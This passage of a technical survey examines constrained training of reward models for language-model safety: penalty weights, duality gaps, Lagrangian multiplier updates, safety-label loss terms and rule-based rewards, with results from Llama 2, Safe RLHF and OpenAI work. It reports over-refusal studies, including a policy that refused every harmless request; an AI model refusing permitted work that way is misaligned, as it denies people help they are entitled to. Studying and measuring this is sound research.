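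In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply the rectified penalty to policies. Their objective is the average reward minus c × max(0, average cost − d), where d is the limit on cost. They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most a tolerance ε if c is at least R_max / ε, where R_max bounds the size of the rewards. The best policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty, so another policy can score higher only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. That extra reward cannot exceed the range of the rewards, so a large c allows only a small violation. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, c has to be at least 1,000. The theorem also allows negative rewards down to −R_max, which doubles the range, so the argument then requires twice the weight.

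This guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" in the title suggests. It limits only the average cost, so individual answers can still be very harmful. It also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and the cosine problem shows that this assumption can fail. Finally, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight instead of the one given by the formula, and rely on experiments to show that it is sufficient.

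### Whether large models escape the problem

The cosine problem has one variable, while a reward model may have billions, and there is a good theoretical reason, based on the duality gap, to think that having more variables helps. For any weight λ, the minimum of f + λ(g − ε) is a lower bound on the best loss that respects the limit. The duality gap is that best loss minus the highest such bound over all weights. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the best permitted loss is 0.866 and the highest bound is 0.5, at λ = 1, so the gap is 0.366.

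A coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2 would achieve the missing 0.5. Its average cosine and average sine are both 0.5, which meets the limit. A sufficiently flexible model can mix solutions without randomness by behaving like one solution on some inputs and like the other on the rest. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this fact to show that when a class of functions allows such splicing and no single input has positive probability, the attainable combinations of loss and violation form a convex set, even if the losses are not convex. The duality gap is then zero, provided that some function in the class meets the limits with a margin. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) reaches the same result for policies and shows that it holds approximately for sufficiently rich parametrisations.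 It concludes that fixed weights and constraints give the same set of best trade-offs.

If the gap is zero, a rectified penalty with any weight above the Lagrange multiplier removes the violation completely. (In the cosine problem the gap is not zero, which is why the weight had to be three times the multiplier.) *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses an upper bound on the multiplier that requires a policy known to meet the limit by some margin, an assumption called Slater's condition. The multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up, compared with the best permitted one, divided by its margin. Suppose the limit on unsafe answers is 5%, and a policy that refuses everything produces none and gives up 3 units of reward. The multiplier is then at most 3 / 0.05, or 60.

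These results weaken the case against fixed weights, but a zero gap guarantees only that the best values agree, so the weight may still fail to single out the right model. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing each available move with probability one half solves the problem, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

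Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. With equal weights below 1, it returns to the base at every opportunity and spends only half its time in the two regions combined, not the required two thirds. With equal weights above 1, its best policy is to enter one region and stay there. With unequal weights, it ignores the region with the lower weight. With both weights at exactly 1, every policy receives the same reward, so the wrong policies are as optimal as the correct one. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) calls the difficulty of getting from the right weight to a good model "primal recovery" and describes it as a fundamental limitation of duality in general.

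Policy training for language models usually avoids such ties, because the objective includes a penalty for departing from the starting policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the formula for the optimal policy at any weight. That policy is unique as long as the policy can take any form. A fixed weight can then produce exactly the right policy, but a small change in the weight may change the result a lot. One of the paper's examples has a single prompt and two answers. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second 0, but the policy may give the first at most 30% of the time. The starting policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, and the coefficient on the departure penalty is 0.05. By the paper's formula, a safety weight of 1 gives the correct 30%, while a weight of 0.9 gives 76% and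 a weight of 1.1 gives 5%.

For supervised learning, Rahimi and colleagues measure how much of the recovery problem remains. The best multiplier determines only the average violation across several near-optimal models, so any one of them may break the limit. They define the closure-realization gap as how far a returned model can miss its limits as a result. The gap is zero when the best bound varies smoothly with the weight at the optimum. Otherwise, more data will not remove it. Their theorems concern kernel methods, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) derives bounds on how far trained models miss the optimum and the limits, but these bounds depend on properties of the problem that a developer would struggle to measure, such as its sensitivity to small changes in the constraints.

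The gap can also reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem where the policy must stay within its limit under the worst of several possible environments, and the gap is zero only if there is no uncertainty. A developer who wants a safety limit to hold under the worst plausible mix of prompts may face a similar gap.

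### The Lagrangian method

Instead of guessing the multiplier, a developer can let training find it. The Lagrangian method alternates between two updates:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))
2. Change the model's parameters to lower f + λ(g − ε).

Here η is the step size for the weight. When g exceeds its limit, λ rises and the next model update puts more emphasis on the constraint. When g is below the limit, λ falls and the update puts more emphasis on the preference loss. The maximum with zero, called a projection, stops the weight from becoming negative, which would reward the model for moving towards the limit from the safe side. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0.

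In the example with A and B, suppose A's score starts at 2.0, λ starts at zero, η is 0.2, and training refits A's score completely after each change in λ. The first update sets λ to 0.40, which lowers the score to 0.91. The next two raise λ to 0.58 and 0.62, and the score falls to 0.17 and then to 0.03, so the updates approach the multiplier without anyone having to calculate it beforehand.

With η at 0.4, the first update sets λ too high, at 0.80, and the score drops to −0.89. The score is now below the limit, so λ falls to 0.45 and the score climbs back to 0.72. The next scores are −0.51, 0.38 and −0.27. The swings slowly shrink, but every other step breaks the limit. At η = 0.45, the swings grow instead. In this simple case, a smaller step size fixes the problem.

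Real training usually changes the model by one small gradient step per update, which adds another cause of oscillation. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, point out that the multiplier is a running total of past violations. It grows large during a long period above the limit and stays large for some time after the model complies, so the model overshoots. One remedy is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model complies, but a noisy estimate of g can trigger the reset by mistake. Sohrabi and colleagues also found that popular momentum methods, which speed up ordinary training, failed to stop the oscillations.

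They recommend damping, which adds a term for the change in the violation since the previous update. Writing v for the current violation g − ε, the rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + ηv + ω(v − previous v)).

Suppose the violation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, with η = 0.1 and ω = 0.4. The first term adds 0.03 to λ and the damping term subtracts 0.08, so the weight starts to fall before the model reaches the limit. Engineers call this kind of update rule a proportional-integral (PI) controller and use it in thermostats and cruise control.

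Damping can also reach solutions that the plain method misses. In the cosine problem, f + λ(g − ε) is concave for every λ, so the plain method either circles the solution or gets stuck at an endpoint. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that damping has much the same effect as adding a squared penalty, (ω/2)(g − ε)², to the objective. A large enough ω makes the function convex near the solution. With ε = 0.5, the second derivative at π/6 is −1.15 and the squared penalty adds 0.75ω, so ω must exceed about 1.54. With ε = 0.8, the threshold is about 4.6. Ramirez and colleagues used a damping coefficient of 12 and recovered arcsin ε at every limit they tested.

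A developer would not know the threshold beforehand, because it depends on the solution. Choosing a very large ω would not solve this, because it makes the problem ill-conditioned (much steeper in some directions than in others) and can slow training. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien warn that the equivalence holds only when the model takes a single gradient step between updates of λ. If it takes several, they recommend adding the squared penalty explicitly.

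Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed weights with the Lagrangian method on a small classification task with 400 data points, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. The Lagrangian method reached 70% with step sizes from about 0.002 to 100, and the multiplier settled at about 1.83. On the same grid of values, a fixed weight of 1 gave 54% and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75%. They concede that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that meets the target, so the experiment shows that the Lagrangian method is easier to tune. The task also did not need damping, so the method may have been easier to use here than it would be on a large reward model.

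### Whether the final model meets the limit

Many guarantees for the Lagrangian method apply to the average of all the models produced during training, but a developer deploys only one, usually the last. Li and colleagues illustrate how the last one can end up far from the solution with a problem in which one player changes x to raise the product x × y while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far away as at the start.

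In each round, Li and colleagues' method first predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses the predictions to make the actual update. They prove that the last policy and multipliers approach the solution, and that a measure of the remaining error has an upper bound that shrinks by a constant factor every round. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a starting policy that gives every possible answer some probability. It also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer directly. Liu and colleagues prove convergence for two other safe-training algorithms, again for policies that can represent any behaviour over a finite set of situations and actions.

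Language models lack this freedom because they share parameters across all prompts. For such policies, Li and colleagues prove only that the final policy is in a neighbourhood of the best policy available. The size of the neighbourhood is a per-round error term times 2 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the bound shrinks. If ρ is 0.99, the multiple is 200. The error term also depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer, which is tiny for a long text, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice.

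Pandit and colleagues claim that a Lagrangian approach cannot achieve a guarantee that needs no averaging. The theorem of Li and colleagues contradicts this for idealised policies. Neither side has proved that the deployed policy of a real language model meets its limit, because one theorem assumes a perfect optimum and the other leaves an error that nobody has measured.

Li and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, and reported that their own method ended with higher reward and better safety scores. Their implementation differs from the algorithm in the proof because it applies the prediction only to the multiplier. There, the prediction has the same form as damping with ω equal to η, although on a logarithmic scale. The result is therefore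 better evidence for damping than for the theorem, and it doesn't show how much instability would hurt the standard method at ordinary step sizes.

### Limits, weights and accountability

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed weight, unlike a limit, is not a public commitment. This objection would hold even if the mathematics always worked out. If a developer raises the permitted rate of unsafe answers from 0.1% to 1%, anyone who reads the specification can see that she has relaxed the requirement. If she lowers a penalty weight from 5 to 3, the effect may be the same, but the change looks like routine tuning. A language model that was never supposed to give unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, although nobody proposed that trade. A stated limit is also a claim about the finished model that is either true or false, so outsiders can check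 and dispute it.

This is a strong argument for stating limits, but a weaker one for any particular training method. A developer can train with a fixed weight, publish a limit, and test the finished model against it. She can also quietly weaken a constraint, for instance by changing the classifier used to label answers as unsafe. In reward modelling, a limit on the scores of unsafe answers applies only to the reward model, and a policy trained on those scores may still produce unsafe answers. A public commitment about behaviour therefore has to refer to the policy, which needs to be measured separately.

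One reply that Ramirez and colleagues consider is that many quantities are preferences with no natural threshold, and they agree that penalties suit these cases. For example, the squared-score penalty encodes the belief that most scores are moderate. No particular score is unacceptable, so a hard limit would set a threshold that the developer doesn't believe in. A rule that unsafe answers must never outscore refusals is closer to a requirement.

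Another reply is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Training estimates violations from small batches of data, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal, and damping it adds settings that need tuning. Ramirez and colleagues answer that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that the difficulty shifts to choosing the weight, which often takes repeated training runs. Their answer is convincing where a requirement is firm and the right weight is unknown, but less so where a moderate rectified penalty already meets the limit by a clear margin. They accept that fixed penalties often give an adequate baseline.

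The most serious objection for safety is that a model can meet its limit on the training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues also accept this, but respond that a penalty need not generalise any better. A stated limit gives the developer a simple way to allow for the difference between training and new data. If the requirement is that at most 1% of unsafe answers score above zero, she can train to a limit of 0.5% and check that the model meets the 1% limit on answers it has never seen.

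## Experiments on reward models: adding safety labels to the loss

A real network computes all its scores with shared parameters, so only experiments can show whether a safety term preserves the fit to preference data. The simplest term to test uses safety labels. A judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the loss rises when the answer's score is on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

### Meta's test on Llama 2

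Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested such a term in *Llama 2*. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and added the term to the safety model. To produce the safety data, annotators wrote prompts, many of them meant to provoke unsafe answers, then chose the better of two answers under Meta's safety guidelines and recorded which were safe. In 18% of the pairs the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The researchers left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed that people would also prefer the safer answer. This removed the only pairs in which the safety labels conflict with the preference ranking.

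Meta's researchers added an "auxiliary safety loss" to teach the reward model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They give no formula for it in their account of the test, but a term of this kind is normally a logistic loss on each label: −log σ(r) for a safe answer and −log σ(−r) for an unsafe one. This form fits how they measured the result, since they counted an unsafe answer as caught when σ(r) was below 0.5, meaning the score r was below zero. They compared the model with and without the term on held-out pairs from Meta's own annotators.

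| Measure (%) | Without the safety loss | With the safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy, safe answer preferred to an unsafe one | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Unsafe answers caught (recall) | 73.0 | 90.4 |

The average is low because many pairs were close to a tie. The finished safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when the annotator called one answer "significantly better", but only 55.3% when the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure.

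Accuracy rose slightly in every category, so there is no sign that the label term harmed the ranking. It is less clear that the term improved it. If the test pairs have the same mix of categories as the whole data set, about half of the 0.8-point gain comes from pairs with two safe answers, where the labels don't indicate which answer is better. The network may have learned something general about harm from the labels that also helps with close calls. But the gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Eisenstein and colleagues retrained reward models with different random seeds and found that accuracy varied by similar amounts, and Touvron and colleagues report only one figure for each version, with no measure of the variation between runs.

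The rise in recall, more than 17 points, is much too large for that explanation. It is still less impressive than it looks, because the model trained without labels had no reason to put the border between safe and unsafe at zero. If the scores of unsafe answers were normally distributed, subtracting about 0.7 standard deviations from every score would raise recall from 73.0% to 90.4% without changing any ranking. It would also push more safe answers below zero, and the ablation does not report how many safe answers either version wrongly flagged. The test therefore shows that training with labels makes zero a meaningful border between safe and unsafe answers, which is useful to anyone who wants to apply a threshold. It gives much weaker evidence that the model became better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, and the best of that evidence is the rise from 93.0% to 94.3% on pairs with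 one safe and one unsafe answer.

A single ablation on a developer's own test set can show that adding a label term need not reduce accuracy on similar data. The test pairs in this ablation came from the same annotation project as the training data, and the researchers had removed the pairs most likely to cause problems. They compared training with and without the term but did not vary its weight, and they reported accuracy but not held-out loss or calibration. A developer who uses a single reward model for helpfulness and safety is in a different position, because her judges will sometimes prefer an unsafe answer that is more useful. On such pairs, a label term has to change the ranking to have any effect.

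### Labels as comparisons with a virtual answer

Dai and colleagues use the same kind of term in their cost model, where a higher score means a more harmful answer. Their annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt by harmlessness. Each prompt had 3 to 6 different answers, which gave 3 to 15 pairs.

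The label term treats each label as a comparison with a virtual answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a real answer with cost c is the more harmful of the two:

P(real answer more harmful) = σ(c − 0) = σ(c).

Labelling an answer unsafe means judging it more harmful than the virtual answer, so its loss is −log σ(c). Labelling it safe means judging it less harmful, which has probability σ(0 − c), so its loss is −log σ(−c). The cost-model loss adds one of these terms for each answer to the ordinary ranking term.

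The virtual answer resembles Glickman's phantom player, which pulls ratings towards zero. But a safety label is a real judgement in one direction, so it pushes the cost away from zero.

The derivation also explains why the label term has no tuned weight. Rankings and labels both enter the loss as log-probabilities under the same model, so they are added with equal weight. This assumes that both kinds of judgement are equally reliable and follow the same logistic curve. If annotators label answers more consistently than they rank them, or the reverse, a weight other than one would fit the data better. Each pair has one ranking and two labels, so labels supply two thirds of the terms in the loss.

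Dai and colleagues trained new models in each of three rounds, and later a unified pair of models on balanced data from all the rounds. They report these accuracies on test data:

| Model and measure (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |
| Helpfulness model, ranking | 78.13 | 75.73 | 77.32 | 73.95 |

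The cost model ranks responses and predicts their safety labels reasonably well, but the table does not show how the labels affected the ranking. The paper does not include the ablation that would measure this, which is to train the cost model on the same pairs with and without the label term and compare ranking accuracy. Its experiment on the design of the cost model instead compares the policies that result from different cost signals. The helpfulness model has no label term and ranks about as accurately, but it predicts a different judgement, so its accuracy does not show how well the cost model would rank without the labels.

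The drop in classification accuracy after the first round is also hard to interpret, because both the data and the loss changed. Each round used new answers from the latest policy, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on it. As the policy became safer, its remaining failures were probably harder to spot. After the first round, the researchers also added a penalty on squared costs to the loss.

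### When labels leave the ranking alone

Suppose both answers to a prompt are harmful, and the cost model gives the worse one a cost of 0.5 and the milder one a cost of −0.5. The ranking is correct, and the ranking loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. But the milder answer's negative cost classifies it as safe, so the label loss is high, at 0.474 + 0.974 = 1.448.

Adding 1 to both costs makes them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is still 1, so the ranking loss stays at 0.313, but the label loss falls to 0.201 + 0.474 = 0.675. Adding 5 instead would reduce the label loss to about 0.015, again without changing the predicted preference. The labels determine where the pair lies on the scale, with the distance between the two answers set by the comparison.

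The same holds for two safe answers, which can both move down. When one answer is safe and the other unsafe, the labels also affect the gap, but in the direction a consistent judge would choose. The separate roles of the labels and the preference data help explain why Meta could add a label term without losing accuracy.

### When labels and rankings conflict

Labels can distort the ranking if judges disagree about them. Suppose 80% of judges find answer A more harmful than answer B, while 60% label A unsafe and 60% label B unsafe. Fitting the labels alone gives both answers a cost of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, while fitting the rankings alone makes A's cost 1.386 higher than B's. Minimising the complete loss gives A a cost of 0.85 and B a cost of zero, and the predicted share of judges who find A more harmful falls from 80% to 70%. If all the judges had labelled both answers unsafe, the two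 costs could have risen together and the prediction would have stayed at 80%.

Noise in the rankings causes the opposite error. If every judge labels A unsafe and B safe, but 20% of the rankings still name B as the more harmful answer, the labels keep pushing the costs apart, and the predicted probability that A is more harmful rises from 80% to about 96%. The model becomes overconfident, but an accuracy test would miss this because the order is still right. Such noise is a realistic concern because Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another on only about two thirds of their safety judgements.

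A penalty on the size of the scores can also make the labels conflict with the ranking. The argument that labels leave the ranking alone assumes that both costs can move as far as the labels require, but a penalty on squared costs discourages large moves. Dai and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.01 in rounds 2 and 3, to stabilise training and improve performance on new data. For two safe answers, one of which judges always find worse, the ranking term and squared penalty alone give the lowest loss when the costs differ by about 3.9, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 98%. With the labels added, the best costs are about −2.5 and −5.4, so the gap shrinks to 2.9 and the predicted preference to 95%, because the squared penalty discourages the large negative cost that would satisfy both the label and the ranking. The effect is small at this weight but would grow with a larger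 one.

Pandit and colleagues see a more serious problem. They argue that rankings can outweigh the labels, so the cost model gives a safe answer an unsafe score only because annotators compared it with even safer ones. A prompt with k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so with five answers there are two comparisons for every label. In their example, a very safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge another safe answer to be slightly worse. With two comparisons per label, the best cost for that other answer is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe.

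The example's arithmetic is correct, but it uses a different loss from the one Dai and colleagues published, which adds both labels for every pair. An answer that appears in four pairs therefore has its label counted four times. With one label for each comparison, the best cost in the example is −0.45, however many such comparisons there are. The example also depends on holding the safer answer's cost at −0.9. If that cost could fall too, both costs could be well below zero and still differ by as much as the rankings require. The objection does apply to a developer who counts each label only once and also limits the size of the scores, but she can avoid the problem by giving the label term more weight as the number of answers per prompt grows.

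### Later cost models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses the same combination of rankings and labels, mostly for simulated robots and cars. Judges compare whole runs of behaviour, called trajectories, and label each one safe or unsafe. A hypothetical trajectory that only just meets the safety limit replaces the virtual answer.

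Li, Ruan and Geng point out that a cost model can rank and classify every run correctly and still make an unsafe policy look safe, because safe training usually limits the average cost. Suppose two safe runs have learned costs of −1 and an unsafe run has a learned cost of 1. The average is −0.33, so the policy appears to meet a limit of zero. If the unsafe run was a disaster that should have had a cost of 5, the average should have been 1. Such cases are common in robotics, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others. According to Li, Ruan and Geng, Bradley-Terry models tend to spread costs symmetrically and so underestimate these rare, very costly failures.

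Their remedy is a margin on the label term, which they call a dead zone. For an unsafe run, the loss becomes −log σ(c − δ) instead of −log σ(c), where δ is a positive number. With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5 has a loss of 0.97 instead of 0.47, and the upward pull on its cost increases from 0.38 to 0.62. They prove that, from the same starting point, the margin gives every unsafe run a higher cost at each later step of training. However, the proof covers only the label term, and only the case where each run's cost moves independently. It also shows only that the costs become higher, which is an improvement only if they were too low.

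In a navigation task where the true cost had to average no more than 20, a policy trained with the plain rankings-and-labels cost model ended at 26.97. The new method ended at 18.50, close to the 20.70 of a policy trained on the true costs. Its return was slightly lower, at 23.41 against 24.26. On a harder task, in which the robot had to push a box, the new method met the limit of 35 while the plain model reached 41.85, but the return fell by about a fifth. The new method also includes a term that rewards variation in the learned costs, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the margin. A separate test isolated it by varying δ. A margin of 0.1 helped only slightly, 1 worked best, and 2 made the policy too cautious and the learned costs less accurate.

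A developer therefore still has to choose δ, although the label term has no tuned weight. Li, Ruan and Geng fix δ during the initial training, then adjust it while the policy learns. They compare the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe with the share that judges label unsafe in a fresh batch, and change δ to bring the two shares closer. They also tried a simpler approach, training the plain model to a stricter limit, as low as 10 instead of 20. This reduced the true cost, but they report a worse balance between cost and reward. Their method assumes error-free feedback, so labels and rankings agree more easily than they would with real crowdworkers.

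They also ran a preliminary test on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the data of Dai and colleagues. Another language model judged the resulting policy somewhat more harmless than one trained by the original method, with a win rate of 82.1% compared with 76.5%. This is encouraging for the policy, but it does not show whether the margin changed the cost model's fit to the comparisons.

Pandit and colleagues dropped the rankings and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They compared it with Dai and colleagues' cost model on 1,000 answers from that team's policy. The labels-only model marked 786 answers as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. The older model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. Both models were right about 91% of the time when they marked an answer as safe, but the older one identified at most 12% of the safe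 answers. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to the older model's sensitivity to keywords. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

The comparison shows that the older model works badly on these answers at a threshold of zero, but it doesn't establish that the rankings are the cause. The newer model started from a chat model that had already gone through Meta's safety training, and its training data deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words. The older model started from a plain pretrained model. As with Meta's recall figures, a count at one threshold can't distinguish a poor ordering from a misplaced zero point. If the older model's scores were all too high, a different threshold might recover many of the safe answers.

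Neither paper repeats the Llama 2 ablation, so they don't show whether that result holds for newer models. Li, Ruan and Geng varied the margin on the labels, and Pandit and colleagues removed the rankings. A proper repeat would keep the comparisons, base model and training settings the same, add or remove only the label term, and report both the ranking loss on held-out pairs and the share of safe answers wrongly flagged. It would also need to include the pairs Meta left out, in which the judge preferred the unsafe answer.

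## Experiments on reward models: scoring written safety rules

A label that marks an answer as safe or unsafe doesn't explain why. Developers often have much more detailed written policies, for example that a refusal should be short and should not criticise the user. Several research teams have turned such rules into scores by having a language model grade each answer against each rule. Combining the grades requires a weight for each rule, which raises the same problem as the weight of a penalty, because the developer must either choose it or fit it to the preference data.

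### From a written rule to a number

The simplest way to score an answer against a safety rule is to ask a language model for a grade between 0 and 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, tried this with Llama3-70B, which mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. They got finer grades by asking whether the answer followed the rule and reading off the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". These probabilities fluctuated when the rule was unrelated to the conversation, for example when an animal-protection rule was paired with a question about cybercrime. They therefore added a third option, "Irrelevant", and used P(Yes) − P(No) as the grade. If the model gives "Irrelevant" a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each, the grade is zero.

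The accuracy of the grades depends heavily on which model assigns them. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tested four sizes of OpenAI model on 518 answers they had labelled by hand. The largest, similar in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time on average. The smallest was right 43.8% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Even the largest was right only 82.9% of the time when judging whether an answer fully complied with the request.

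### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues start from a policy that assigns one of three responses to each kind of request: compliance, a brief "hard" refusal, or a "soft" refusal, which also expresses sympathy and is reserved for self-harm. They break the policy down into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as that it contains a short apology or that it contains disallowed content. They use combinations of propositions to place each answer in one of five classes, from ideal to disallowed.

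The grader's probabilities for the propositions and classes are the features φ, and the total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ.

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model that was trained on helpfulness comparisons and then kept frozen. Training adjusts only the weights w, and there are just 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response.

The comparisons for fitting these weights don't come from human judges. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers to order. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. The written policy determines their ranking. The loss for each pair is

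max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is known as the hinge loss. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a set of bomb-making instructions a score of 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. Without the rules the loss is 2.5, so the rule scores have to favour the refusal by at least 2.5. Once they do, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on the weights. The hinge loss thus resembles a rectified penalty, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the two scores apart.

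Mu and colleagues also applied weight decay, and picked the largest value that did not raise the error rate on their test set. This is a sensible way to choose a penalty weight, but the test set is then no longer an independent check. With the largest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.52% for requests that the model should answer. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2% and 32.7%. These rates measure agreement with the written policy, not with people. Some of that agreement follows from the design, because they had used the same rule-based grading to screen the synthetic answers.

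To measure over-refusal, the researchers counted how often the models did not refuse requests that the policy says to answer. They used 588 prompts of their own and 198 from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The grader judged the answers. As a check, members of the team also judged answers to 283 harmless and 70 harmful prompts without knowing which model had written them. The researchers also tested safety on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

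The experiment compared three policies. The first learned from helpfulness comparisons alone. The second also learned from human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the helpfulness model plus the rule scores.

| Training signal | No unsafe content, blind human test (%) | Harmless requests answered, blind human test (%) | No unsafe content, WildChat (%) |
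|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Rule scores | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 |

Mu and colleagues summarise the blind test with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of its two columns. The score is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human data and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. It weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. On WildChat, the policy trained with rules gave unsafe answers about twenty times as often as the one trained on human data (4.0% against 0.2%), so a developer with a strict limit on unsafe answers might still prefer the human data.

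The human data had caused a much worse problem at first. The first policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons. This happened because only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The team fixed this by adding low-ranked refusals to every harmless prompt, and the table shows the corrected version. Evidently, even a little safety data can distort scores on harmless requests. Rule scores can correct some of this distortion. When the researchers added them to the corrected human-data reward model, the share of harmless requests that a medium-sized policy answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%.

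The rules are not responsible for all of the improvement in safety, because the rule-trained policy had also learned to imitate the ideal synthetic answers. In medium-sized models, 84.9% of answers were free of unsafe content with helpfulness training alone, 89.2% with the imitation added, and 94.5% with the rule scores as well. (Judging by the paper's text, its table of raw results swaps the safety and over-refusal headings for these models.)

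### Choosing five rules for each pair

Li, Gao and colleagues use rules to produce the preference labels themselves. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept 100 that overlapped as little as possible. Grading two answers on all 100 takes 200 judgements, and most of the rules have no bearing on a given conversation. They therefore select the five rules with the highest values of

|grade of A − grade of B| + γ × relevance.

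Relevance is the similarity between numerical representations of the rule and the prompt, and γ is 2. The researchers calculated these values for 63,000 pairs of answers, then trained a small language model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules without grading all 100.

For each new pair, Llama3-70B grades both answers on the five rules, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The reward model starts from Skywork, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, and trains on only 1,000 of these labeled pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The loss has no penalty term, so the rules affect training only through the labels.

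The relevance term does not always prevent odd choices of rules. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for ideas for short videos about pets, and the selected rules include one about privacy but not the one about animal welfare. The animal welfare rule has the highest relevance of any rule, 0.26, but the two answers' grades on it differ by only 0.04, so its total is 0.56. The grades on the privacy rule differ by 0.53, so its total is at least 0.75 even if its relevance is 0.11, the lowest of any rule for this prompt.

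The paper also proves that selecting the rules with the largest grade differences gives the most information about the correct preference. The proof assumes that a rule's vote is correct with probability σ(d), where d is the difference between the grades the two answers receive under that rule. Under this assumption, two rules with the same difference are equally likely to vote correctly, whatever they are about, and the result follows almost directly. The proof does not show whether the rules with the largest differences are the ones that matter.

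Li, Gao and colleagues tested the reward model on the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench and compared several ways of labelling the same training pairs.

| Source of the labels | All safety pairs (%) | "Do Not Answer" requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Skywork before training) | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Five random rules per pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4's overall verdict | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
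| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five selected rules | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

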